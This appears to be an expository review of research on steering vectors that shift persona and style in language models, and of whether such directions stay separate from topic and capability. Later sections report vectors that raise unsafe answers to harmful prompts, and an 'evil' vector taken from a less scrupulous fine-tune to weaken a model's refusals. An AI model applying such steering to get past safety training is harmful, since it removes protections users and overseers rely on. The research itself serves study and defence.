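# Steering vectors for persona and style in language models, and whether they are distinct from topic and capability

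## What a persona direction is, and what would show that it is distinct

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model to shift its behaviour in a chosen way, such as making its answers warmer or more formal. They can add it to the model's weights, which are permanent, or to its activations, which the model computes afresh for every text. In both cases the vector defines a direction, and a multiplier called the scale sets how far the model moves along it. Researchers have made such vectors for personality traits, sentiment, writing styles and topics such as weddings.

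Persona here means the character traits that a model's answers express. Style means how a text is written, apart from what it says. Topic means what a text is about, including its facts and subject vocabulary, and capability means how well a model does tasks with checkable answers. These definitions can be hard to apply. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how companies turn raw language models into assistants, prints two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt answer tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm answer opens with sympathy, then suggests one quick practice run, a choice of one or two main points, and rest. Lambert presents the pair as a difference in style, but the advice also differs, since the warm answer suggests fewer practice runs and adds the tip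 about main points. Most experiments on persona and style directions bear on some version of the question of whether a model can get the warmth without the change in advice, though few are framed that way.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a term usually credited to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early steering experiments, the stream holds 1,600 of these temporary numbers, called activations, at each token position.

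The weights are the numbers that the layers compute with, and most of them are in matrices. A typical step inside a layer takes an activation h and returns Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a list of numbers called the bias. Training sets W and b, and afterwards they stay the same for every text.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, for instance a few thousand conversations in which the assistant is cheerful. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the cheaper method that most persona experiments in weight space now use. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The step then computes

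W₀h + (α/r)·BA·h

Here A reduces the activation to r numbers, and B expands them back to full width. The rank r is small, often between 1 and 64, and the constant α sets the size of the update. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. One matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while A and B at rank 4 have about 98,000 between them. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even at that width. After training, an engineer can add the product BA to W₀, which leaves an ordinary weight matrix of the original size.

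### Three ways to make a direction

An activation direction comes from two groups of answers. In the version that Lambert describes, a language model receives the name and description of a trait and writes pairs of standing instructions, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both. The experimenter records the activations at one layer, averages them over each answer, and subtracts:

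v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

While the model writes, the experimenter adds av to h at that layer at every token. A positive scale a strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The weights don't change, and setting a to zero restores the original model.

A task vector is a difference between two sets of weights. Write θ₀ for all the weights of a model before fine-tuning and θ₁ for the weights afterwards:

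τ = θ₁ − θ₀, and the edited model is θ₀ + λτ

When the scale λ is 1, the result is the fine-tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 apply the change more weakly, and negative values move the model away from what the fine-tuning taught. The problem is that τ contains everything the fine-tuning taught. If the training texts are cheerful conversations about cooking, τ contains both cheerfulness and cooking, plus any habits of length and layout in the texts.

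A contrastive weight direction uses a second training run to try to remove weight changes unrelated to the behaviour. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tunes one copy of the model towards the behaviour and another against it, using LoRA adapters on every linear layer, then takes the difference between their weights.

w = θ₊ − θ₋, and the edited model is θ₀ + λw

Both copies start from θ₀, so w equals τ₊ − τ₋, the difference of two task vectors. Anything that both runs changed in the same way drops out. That is a real advantage over a single task vector, but it depends on the two runs making the shared changes alike, and nothing in the training procedure forces them to. (With LoRA one has to subtract the products, B₊A₊ − B₋A₋. Subtracting the A matrices and the B matrices separately gives something else.)

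Work on steering through a model's weights goes back to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term "task vector". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting change in weights, the task vector, from the original model lowered that share to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9, and a random vector of the same size changed neither figure. For steering through activations, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) credits Subramani and colleagues with earlier steering vectors, which had to be found by a slow numerical search. Turner and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and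 on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference while the model continued other text. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

### A fixed vector is a bias, a weight change is not

The activation method and the weight methods are more alike in mathematical form than in how they operate. Adding a scaled steering vector av to the output of the step Wh + b gives Wh + (b + av), so the vector acts as a change to the bias. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to put both families into one formula. The steering vector contributes the same av for every input, while a change ΔW to the matrix contributes ΔW·h, which depends on h. Turner and colleagues had already called their vectors "virtual bias terms", though they added them only at some token positions,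 whereas a true bias acts at all of them.

A toy model shows how adding a fixed vector differs from changing the weights. Suppose each activation has just three numbers, for how warm the manner is, how medical the subject is, and how long the answer is. (In a real model, no single number has such a clear meaning.) A blunt, short answer about travel has the activation (1, 0, 1), and a blunt, short answer about medicine has (1, 4, 1). Adding the fixed vector (2, 0, 0) gives (3, 0, 1) and (3, 4, 1), so both answers become equally warm. A rank-1 LoRA update could instead change the weights so that A reads the medical number and B adds half of it to warmth. The medical answer again becomes (3, 4, 1), but the travel answer stays at (1, 0, 1) because its medical number is zero. No fixed vector added at that layer could make the medical answer warmer without also changing the travel answer.

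A weight direction can therefore tie a trait to a topic in a way that tests on familiar prompts would miss. Testing on subjects far from the training texts matters for any steering method, but especially for weight directions.

The contrast has limits. A fixed vector adds the same amount at its own layer, but the later layers are not linear, so its effect on the output still depends on the activation it is added to, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also showed, in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, that small weight changes and small activation shifts can match to first order, though how closely depends on where in the layer the shift is applied. Their best shifts came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. But those shifts were trained and could vary with the input,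 which a persona vector made by subtracting two means cannot do. They also prove that a gap remains even for trained shifts, because a weight change inside a layer does not affect the part of the residual stream that bypasses the layer, while a shift applied after the layer has to move that part and the layer's own contribution together.

### How the topic gets into the direction

All of these constructions rest on subtraction, and subtraction removes only what the two sides share. Stay with the toy model. Suppose the experimenter asks one medical question and one travel question, and collects a warm and a blunt answer to each. Warm answers tend to run longer, so their activations are (3, 4, 2) and (3, 0, 2), and the blunt ones are (1, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The warm mean is (3, 2, 2), the blunt mean is (1, 2, 1), and the direction is

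(3, 2, 2) − (1, 2, 1) = (2, 0, 1)

The medical number cancels because both sides answered the same questions, but length doesn't because it goes along with warmth in every pair. Matched prompts control for differences between the questions, but not for differences that the trait itself brings into the answers.

If the warm examples instead all come from nurses talking to patients, and the blunt ones all come from a travel desk, the direction becomes (3, 4, 2) − (1, 0, 1) = (2, 4, 1). The experimenter labels it "warmth", but its largest component is medicine. Adding it to the blunt travel answer, (1, 0, 1), gives (3, 4, 2), exactly the activation of a warm medical answer. A traveller who asked about trains gets a sympathetic answer that discusses symptoms. The matched direction would have given (3, 0, 2), a warm and slightly longer answer about trains.

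The formula is not specific to style and can also produce topic directions. Turner and colleagues deliberately used it to make a wedding direction. At the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's steered continuations contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without steering. *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (2025) treats "topic shift" and "style shift" as two tasks for a single steering method. Whether a direction represents style therefore depends largely on the examples used to make it.

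Published examples often isolate a trait less cleanly than toy ones. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the sample pair "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went." The subject stays the same, but the medium and the audience change along with the formality, so the direction will contain all three. The paper does test its vectors on prompts with a shifted topic and a shifted genre, which is the right check. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a worse case in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When LLaDA was steered towards formality with internal features picked by contrast and asked for reviews, its output fell into loops of "president of the Senate", because the features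 had brought in the vocabulary of a formal domain rather than a formal way of writing.

One remedy is to remove the facts before comparing the examples. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) replaces names and figures in its example pairs with placeholders, so the specific facts cannot differ between the two sides. This is a sensible precaution, but one side can still make more claims than the other.

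### Three meanings of "distinct"

Papers on steering often call two directions independent, separable or disentangled, but they use these words for three different claims. Each claim needs its own measurement.

#### The directions are geometrically unrelated

The measurement is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and |u| is the length of u. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. In the toy model, the matched direction (2, 0, 1) has a cosine of 0 with the pure medical direction (0, 1, 0), while the leaky one, (2, 4, 1), has a cosine of 0.87 with it and only 0.44 with pure warmth. For weight directions one strings all the changed matrices out into a single long vector first. Ilharco and colleagues found that task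 vectors for different image tasks were mostly close to right angles, with the largest cosines between related tasks such as two sets of handwritten and photographed digits. They speculated that this was why the vectors could be added with little interference. A cosine near 0 is weaker evidence than it looks, however, since in a space of millions of dimensions almost any two vectors come out near 0.

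#### Steering one trait leaves the other scores alone

This is a claim about behaviour, which researchers can test by applying one direction at several scales and measuring the other traits, capability benchmarks, and coherence (whether the output is still fluent and logically connected). Any change outside the target trait is an off-target effect.

For traits, most experiments use the Big Five, the standard five-factor description of human personality, also known by the initials OCEAN. It grew out of the idea that a language has words for the differences between people that matter. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) draws on a list of 70 adjective pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative" for low and high extraversion, which statistical analysis of people's ratings sorts into five groups. Psychologists measure the factors with questionnaires such as the Big Five Inventory.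 Experimenters give the same questionnaires to a model, or they have an LLM judge, a second language model with a scoring rubric, rate its free-form answers. Lambert lists the labels that one steering project used for the two ends of each factor:

| Factor | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Inventive | Consistent |
| Conscientiousness | Dependable | Careless |
| Extraversion | Outgoing | Solitary |
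| Agreeableness | Compassionate | Self-interested |
| Neuroticism | Nervous | Calm |

That project made ten activation directions, one for each label. Outgoing and Solitary had a cosine of −0.843, and the cosines between directions for different factors were small. Yet *PERSONA* (2026), which tests directions with these labels, reports that steering towards Nervous also raised the score for Careless, by 18% of the effect on Nervous. *PERSONA* counts this as a targeted intervention, and for many purposes it may be. But the steering still measurably changed an untargeted trait, even though *PERSONA* calls the directions approximately orthogonal.

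Some spillover of this kind also occurs in people. In the human questionnaire data of *ActTraitBench* (2026), extraversion correlates with neuroticism at −0.44 and with conscientiousness at 0.39. So a direction that makes a model more outgoing and also calmer may be reproducing a correlation found in people, and by extension in human writing. A good extraversion direction therefore doesn't have to leave the other four factors unchanged, though a claim that the traits are separate would still require that.

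Studies often measure capability with two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. GSM8K consists of school-level maths word problems that take several steps and end in a number. The two are sensitive to different damage, because a steering vector acts at every token, and a model that writes out eight lines of working has far more tokens to get wrong than one that answers with a single letter. Turner and colleagues checked their wedding vector on 29,774 sentences of general knowledge and found a negligible effect, but said they had not examined reasoning.

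Showing that a persona direction is distinct requires two controls. The first is evidence that the direction works, because a vector with no effect also leaves topic and capability unchanged. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that some style vectors barely produced their style or made the output incoherent even at their best settings, with rhyme, screenplay form and tweet style among the weakest. The second control is for methods that change the model's weights. Any fine-tuning can change a benchmark score, so the trained adapter should be compared with a control adapter trained by the same procedure but with no target trait.

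Xu and colleagues offer a tidier way to separate the target trait from everything else. For each question they take two matched answers, one with the trait and one without. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the model's preference for the trait, and their sum gives what the paper calls utility, the model's ability to produce a valid answer at all. On Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference rose roughly in a straight line at small scales and then levelled off, while utility was highest near a scale of zero and fell as the scale grew in either direction. Steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes all gave similar curves. These results are useful evidence about the side effects of strong steering, but they cannot show that trait and competence are separate inside the model, because the formula assumes that the two are independent. The utility score also counts only the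 two prepared answers, so it would fall if a steered model moved to a third, equally good wording.

Neither geometric nor behavioural separation between directions guarantees the other. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found nearly orthogonal axes for the Big Five, but explicit personality cues in the prompt easily overrode steering along them. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) breaks a plain mean-difference vector, which had mixed disparate topics, into parts whose effects on the output are easier to tell apart, and describes the independence of those parts as "behavioral rather than geometric". In weight space, *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) traced the success of task arithmetic in vision-language models to weight disentanglement, meaning that each task's direction changes what the model does on that task's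 inputs but not on the others. On this account, the orthogonality that Ilharco and colleagues observed does not explain that success.

#### The text keeps its content while its manner changes

Steering can change the advice a model gives the panicking presenter even if its MMLU score and its other four traits stay the same. Testing for this means comparing the content of the steered and unsteered answers to the same prompt.

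The common shortcut is to turn both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise meaning, and take the cosine. Turner and colleagues used a related measure, the similarity between a film review's opening and the model's continuation. When they steered a LLaMA-3 model from negative to positive sentiment, the share of positive continuations rose from 0.417 to 0.669, and the similarity fell from 0.426 to 0.275. The continuations may have strayed from the film, or they may have stayed on it and praised it, because embeddings also reflect tone, and praise is less similar to a hostile opening than further hostility is. We can't tell which happened from the similarity score, and the same problem arises when steering for warmth or formality.

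A slower check is to list the claims in the unsteered answer and have a person or an LLM judge mark which ones remain in the steered answer and what is new. This would catch the missing practice runs. It works best for styles that can be applied without dropping claims, as formality mostly can. A tweet can't hold everything in a page of advice, so an experimenter who steers toward that style is asking for some content to be lost.

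## Persona vectors in the model's activations and their effect on reasoning

Most recent work on steering persona through activations builds on *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues automated the difference-of-means method by having language models write the opposed instructions, the test questions and the scoring rubric. Their examples were faults that developers want to catch, such as "evil", sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination (making things up). They used the vectors to steer models, to monitor changes of character during fine-tuning, and to filter training data. Later papers make stronger claims, including that the directions for the Big Five personality traits are roughly at right angles to one another and that personality is entirely separate from reasoning.

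### From a trait's name to a vector

*PERSONA* applies the procedure to the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, ten in all. For each one, a strong language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts and forty questions whose answers could reveal the trait. Half of the questions are for making the vector and half for testing it. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also have the judge score coherence, and they discard every answer that fails either check. Without that filter, the mean would include answers in which the model ignored its instructions. After the subtraction, the experimenter picks the layer where steering works best.

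The choice of layer matters a great deal. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering towards Careless at a scale of 1 gave a score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. At the best layer, *PERSONA* reports these scores for five of its ten vectors:

| Trait steered | Scale −1 | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
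| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Three human experts rated 200 of the steered answers, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.88 or more for every trait, so the scores probably measure traits that people would recognise. The score for Dependable can't rise because the model is already dependable. *PERSONA* attributes the weak response of Self-interested to safety training. That may be true of Qwen, but the same end of the factor, labelled "Antagonistic", reached 4.75 out of 5 on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with different questions. A trait's resistance to steering may therefore depend on the model and the test.

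The automated prompts also introduce content into the vectors. For Consistent, one prompt instructs the model to prefer traditional and established methods, and its opposite instructs it to prefer novel ones. One of the questions then asks how a company should update its business strategy. The two sets of answers will recommend different strategies, so the vector will include a preference about what to advise as well as how to advise it. A hallucination vector must also affect factual accuracy, because the trait is a loss of accuracy. Humour and warmth could be separable from capability, but hallucination is inseparable from it by definition, and sycophancy is nearly so.

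### How independent the Big Five vectors are

The appendix of *PERSONA* lists several large cosines between directions for different Big Five factors, although Lambert's textbook describes such cosines as small. Calm and Dependable have a cosine of 0.751, Outgoing and Careless 0.635, Nervous and Careless 0.601, and Calm and Careless −0.714. These values are large for vectors with thousands of entries. At a cosine of 0.751, more than half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

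*PERSONA* attributes the overlaps to stereotypes the model picked up from its training text, such as the idea that outgoing people pay less attention to detail. This seems plausible, but it doesn't make the overlaps any smaller.

The behavioural evidence that the vectors act independently is better. In one experiment, the researchers held Outgoing at a scale of 1 and moved Compassionate from −1 to 2. At layer 20, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion moved only from 84.2 to 86.1. The result also held at the four neighbouring layers. Adding vectors at moderate strength caused little interference. Inventive and Nervous together gave scores of 87.9 and 44.8, almost the same as each gave alone. The first experiment would have been a harder test with Outgoing and Careless, whose cosine similarity is 0.635, because independence is most in doubt for that pair.

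Steering also changed how often the model responded unsafely to harmful requests. On AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, the unsteered Qwen model gave unsafe answers 25.3% of the time. The Inventive vector at a scale of 1 raised this rate to 29.8%, and Careless raised it to 29.1%. Consistent lowered it to 20.5% and Nervous to 21.1%. The Inventive vector's effect on safety is hard to predict from its name, so tests for off-target effects have to cover more than the other four personality factors.

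In the main result of *PERSONA*, steering vectors scored 9.60 on PersonalityBench, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter and 8.39 for prompting with a single adjective. PersonalityBench has about 90 situational questions for each factor. A judge rates each end of the factor from 1 to 5, and the score adds the two ratings, so the maximum is 10. A vector can therefore produce a trait about as strongly as an adapter can, at least on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The comparison does not test separability, because the benchmark scores only the steered trait. The vectors beat the fine-tuned model on three of the five factors, so that model is not much of an "upper bound", as *PERSONA* calls it.

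A second test in the same work, of a version of the method called PERSONA-FLOW, bears more directly on content. The model first predicts from the conversation how far each trait should move, then answers with those vectors added. Judges preferred its answers to the unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. On "information fidelity", which covers an answer's depth and relevance, it won only 48% to 61%, and for two of the six models it lost slightly more often than it won. In one published example, a food-truck owner who is overwhelmed by work is invited to join a local association. In the unsteered answer, the owner wants to join but needs to manage their time. In the steered answer, the owner sounds far more harried, and convincingly so, but the answer also introduces a failing generator and a difficult health inspector, and the owner is less willing to join, saying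 it is tough to commit right now.

### Why the angle between two vectors settles little

The case for separability often leans on cosines, and there is a mathematical reason to distrust them. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* starts from a linear approximation. For small scales, adding av to the activation changes the model's output scores by roughly aJv, where the matrix J records how strongly each output score depends on each number in the activation. Now suppose that some other vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

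J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Since any multiple of v₀ would do as well, there are infinitely many such vectors, and no test of the model's behaviour can pick out the "true" one.

Parts of a vector that the later layers ignore still affect its cosine with other vectors. We can show this by adding a fourth number, which the later layers ignore, to the toy model of warmth, medicine and length. The warmth vector (2, 0, 0, 0) and the medical vector (0, 4, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 0, 3) steer exactly as the first pair does, but their cosine is 0.50. A cosine can therefore overstate or understate how similar the effects of two vectors are. Some of the overlap between Calm and Dependable could lie in parts of the vectors that do nothing.

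The exact result requires assumptions beyond the algebra. The paper defines equivalence over all prompts, but J differs from prompt to prompt, so a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. J also has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each number in the activation. There are usually far more rows than columns, so a direction with no effect at all is not guaranteed to exist. The paper relies on earlier evidence that such matrices often have a lower effective rank than their size allows. The claim that many directions have almost no effect is more plausible than the exact result.

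Its experiments support the practical claim, with some reservations. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the researchers made vectors for five traits, including formality and agreeableness, and added random orthogonal vectors to them. This changed the outputs by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But the random vectors had a length of one, which may be tiny compared with the original vectors. A more interesting experiment compares the usual mean-difference vector with the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and their effects differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment on Llama, the two vectors had a negative cosine but nearly the same effect. However, the effect sizes only measure the difference between the two vectors' effects, so the vectors would also look equivalent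 if neither changed the sentiment.

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, provides evidence that doesn't depend on the linear approximation. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using vectors built from seven kinds of prompt. The prompts varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the final answer. For each behaviour, the seven vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

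What did predict success was how consistent the examples were. For each pair of answers one can subtract the two activations and take the cosine between that single difference and the average of them all. Where these cosines were high, the vector steered strongly and seldom pushed an answer the wrong way. Where the differences scattered, it worked badly. The second predictor was how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. Braun projects every activation onto the vector and computes

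d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. A large d′ means two distinct clusters, and a small one means that they overlap. Braun's interpretation is that a single straight direction is too simple a description of some behaviours. Llama 2 is old and choosing between two options is a narrow test, so one shouldn't carry the numbers over to essays or conversations. The check itself is cheap, though, and it could warn an experimenter that a vector is too weak for an unchanged MMLU score to mean much.

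Persona vectors also change direction during training but keep their effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the first stage of OLMo-3-7B's training, when the model learns to predict ordinary text. Because a model at this stage can't follow system prompts, they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the story. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could still steer the finished chat model. The researchers also tested random and shuffled vectors as controls.

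The evil direction reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens of training, while the humour direction had barely emerged by the end. The directions may form earlier than the method can detect, because it only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The rudeness direction evidently forms within the first 1% of training, which suggests that persona directions don't depend on abilities the model learns later. Steering along one of them could still disrupt those abilities.

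### How hundreds of traits are arranged

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that the vectors for different roles and traits vary mostly along a few directions. The researchers collected activations from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models played 275 roles, from editor to ghost, then repeated the work with 240 traits. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. For the roles, between 4 and 19 components captured 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The main direction among the traits ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

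Lu and colleagues interpret this as distance from the model's default character, the helpful assistant that companies train it to be. They define an Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. Traits such as transparent and grounded lie towards the assistant's end, and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic lie towards the other. This may partly explain why Calm and Dependable overlap so heavily in *PERSONA*, though the two papers use different models. Both traits describe a good assistant, so a vector for either would also make the model more like its default self.

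In the same experiments, the role components accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest concerns content and syntax. But what people talk about evidently changes which character the model plays. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant's end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing, and drifted away from it when the user talked about emotional problems or whether AI is self-aware. An embedding of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, though part of that may be due to the user's tone rather than the subject.

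Steering the character also changes the model's factual claims. When the researchers told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the assistant's end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

A steering vector may add little to traits that training has already pushed a model towards. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, measured this for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They classed a trait as natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points, and as steerable if it started lower and gained at least 10. They classed a trait as intractable if it started low and stayed there, or if the model wouldn't produce examples of it. Qwen had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and 1 intractable one. gpt-oss-20b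 had 18 steerable and 29 natural, and it was hard to steer in some personality directions that were easy in Qwen.

All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. These traits are the closest to capability, and steering towards them raised their scores by only about 2 to 4 points on average. The audit didn't systematically test negative scales, so it doesn't show whether a vector could remove resourcefulness. Scores rose most for exaggerated or unwanted traits. Hyperbolic had the largest gain in both models, and hallucinating was among the top five in Qwen.

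Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen with two vectors at a time, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one persisted while the other weakened, and in 40 both lost more than 20 points. Both traits were steerable rather than natural in all 40 of those pairs, and the researchers conclude that natural traits act as anchors.

The text may instead deteriorate because the steering is too strong. Each vector was added at a scale of 2.5, so two steerable vectors together push the model far from its usual state. In *PERSONA*, where vectors added cleanly, the scale was 1. A random vector of the same length would help distinguish interference between traits from excessive steering, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include one.

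### The measured cost in capability

The only capability evidence in *PERSONA* comes from PERSONA-FLOW, which predicts how much to steer. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.71 without it and 0.70 with it, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.64 both times. But PERSONA-FLOW predicted scales close to zero on MMLU questions, and it drops any scale below 0.5, so the model probably answered most questions without steering. The result shows that PERSONA-FLOW avoids steering when a question doesn't call for it, but not that personality and knowledge are separate. Testing that would require holding a trait such as Outgoing or Careless at a scale of 1 or 2 while the model answers, preferably on GSM8K as well.

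Wang (2025), in *The Geometry of Persona*, makes the much larger claim that personality and intelligence "occupy distinct subspaces" inside the model. Wang fine-tuned the last four layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, to recognise fictional characters from three randomly chosen sentences and to predict their Big Five scores, which another language model had supplied. The mean squared error was 0.0113 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Wang describes as about 99% accuracy. Its square root is 0.106, so a typical prediction was off by about a tenth of the scale.

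The paper's evidence that persona is separate from reasoning is a plot and a heat map. The plot projects 1,000 character embeddings into two dimensions and colours them by openness. Characters with similar scores lie near one another, but the plot includes no data on reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning lies elsewhere. The heat map compares how villainous the steered model sounds with its "sanity", meaning whether the text stays coherent, and coherent text can still contain arithmetic errors. The paper claims "negligible degradation in general intelligence benchmarks" but reports no score on any such benchmark.

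The traits' directions are also at right angles partly because Wang's training objective includes a penalty, ‖WᵀW − I‖², that pushes the matrix W, which predicts the five traits, towards independent directions. Finding independence afterwards is therefore not much of a discovery. The penalty also doesn't apply directly to the villain vector used for steering, which is the average embedding of the target character minus a neutral average. The random choice of sentences is meant to remove the topic, but if a character's lines keep mentioning the same people and places, any three of them may be enough to identify the character. On this evidence, the paper has shown that one can make a small model sound like a villain while keeping its text coherent, but it has not separated personality from reasoning.

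Models that write out their reasoning before answering provide another kind of evidence. gpt-oss-20b refused to produce "evil" examples, so Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, and added it to the original. The evil score reached 61.6 out of 100 at the best layer, but varied widely between answers. When the model still refused, the refusal often began in its written reasoning, where it recognised that its answer was becoming harmful and changed course, even though the vector was being applied to every token. A strong persona vector therefore doesn't necessarily control the reasoning, but this result doesn't show whether the model could still do maths.

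The best capability test among these studies belongs to Lu and colleagues. They don't add a fixed vector. Their method, activation capping, intervenes only when the model has moved too far from its assistant character:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the activation is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the activation is at 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2v, moving it up to 5. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-playing data, which is also roughly the average position of assistant answers. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

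They tested the capped models on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona, and on four benchmarks: 1,000 GSM8K problems, 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro (a variant of MMLU), 541 tests of instruction following and 171 of emotional intelligence. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60% with no overall loss of performance, and some settings slightly improved a few scores. Unlike the MMLU test in *PERSONA*, this evaluation covers multi-step reasoning, and the cap was applied at every token.

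The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a model in character, but it is weaker evidence that character and reasoning are separate. Capping pushes the model towards the assistant end of the axis, and technical questions already keep it near there, so a maths problem may seldom trigger much correction. Steering away from the assistant was more harmful, and at high strengths it reduced output quality. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the cap by comparing scores on these same benchmarks, so the best setting will look a little better than it would on new questions.

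## Personality and style vectors made by subtracting weights

A model's weights need to be changed only once, and the result is an ordinary model that other people can copy, test or fine-tune again. Two papers from 2025 use this approach to change persona and style. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tune a model on a personality trait and subtract the original model's weights. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, instead subtract the weights of a model trained on the opposite style. Later work on sycophancy and refusal also subtracts an opposite model. The first method leaves much more in the vector besides the trait.

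### Big Five traits minus the original model

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Big5-Chat, a set of 100,000 example dialogues, with 10,000 for the high end and 10,000 for the low end of each Big Five factor. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of the ten groups and subtracted the original weights, which gave ten task vectors per model.

The researchers measured the traits by turning the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory into interview questions and having GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.92. The researchers also had each model write a 300-word self-introduction, and counted the emotional, social and other kinds of words in it.

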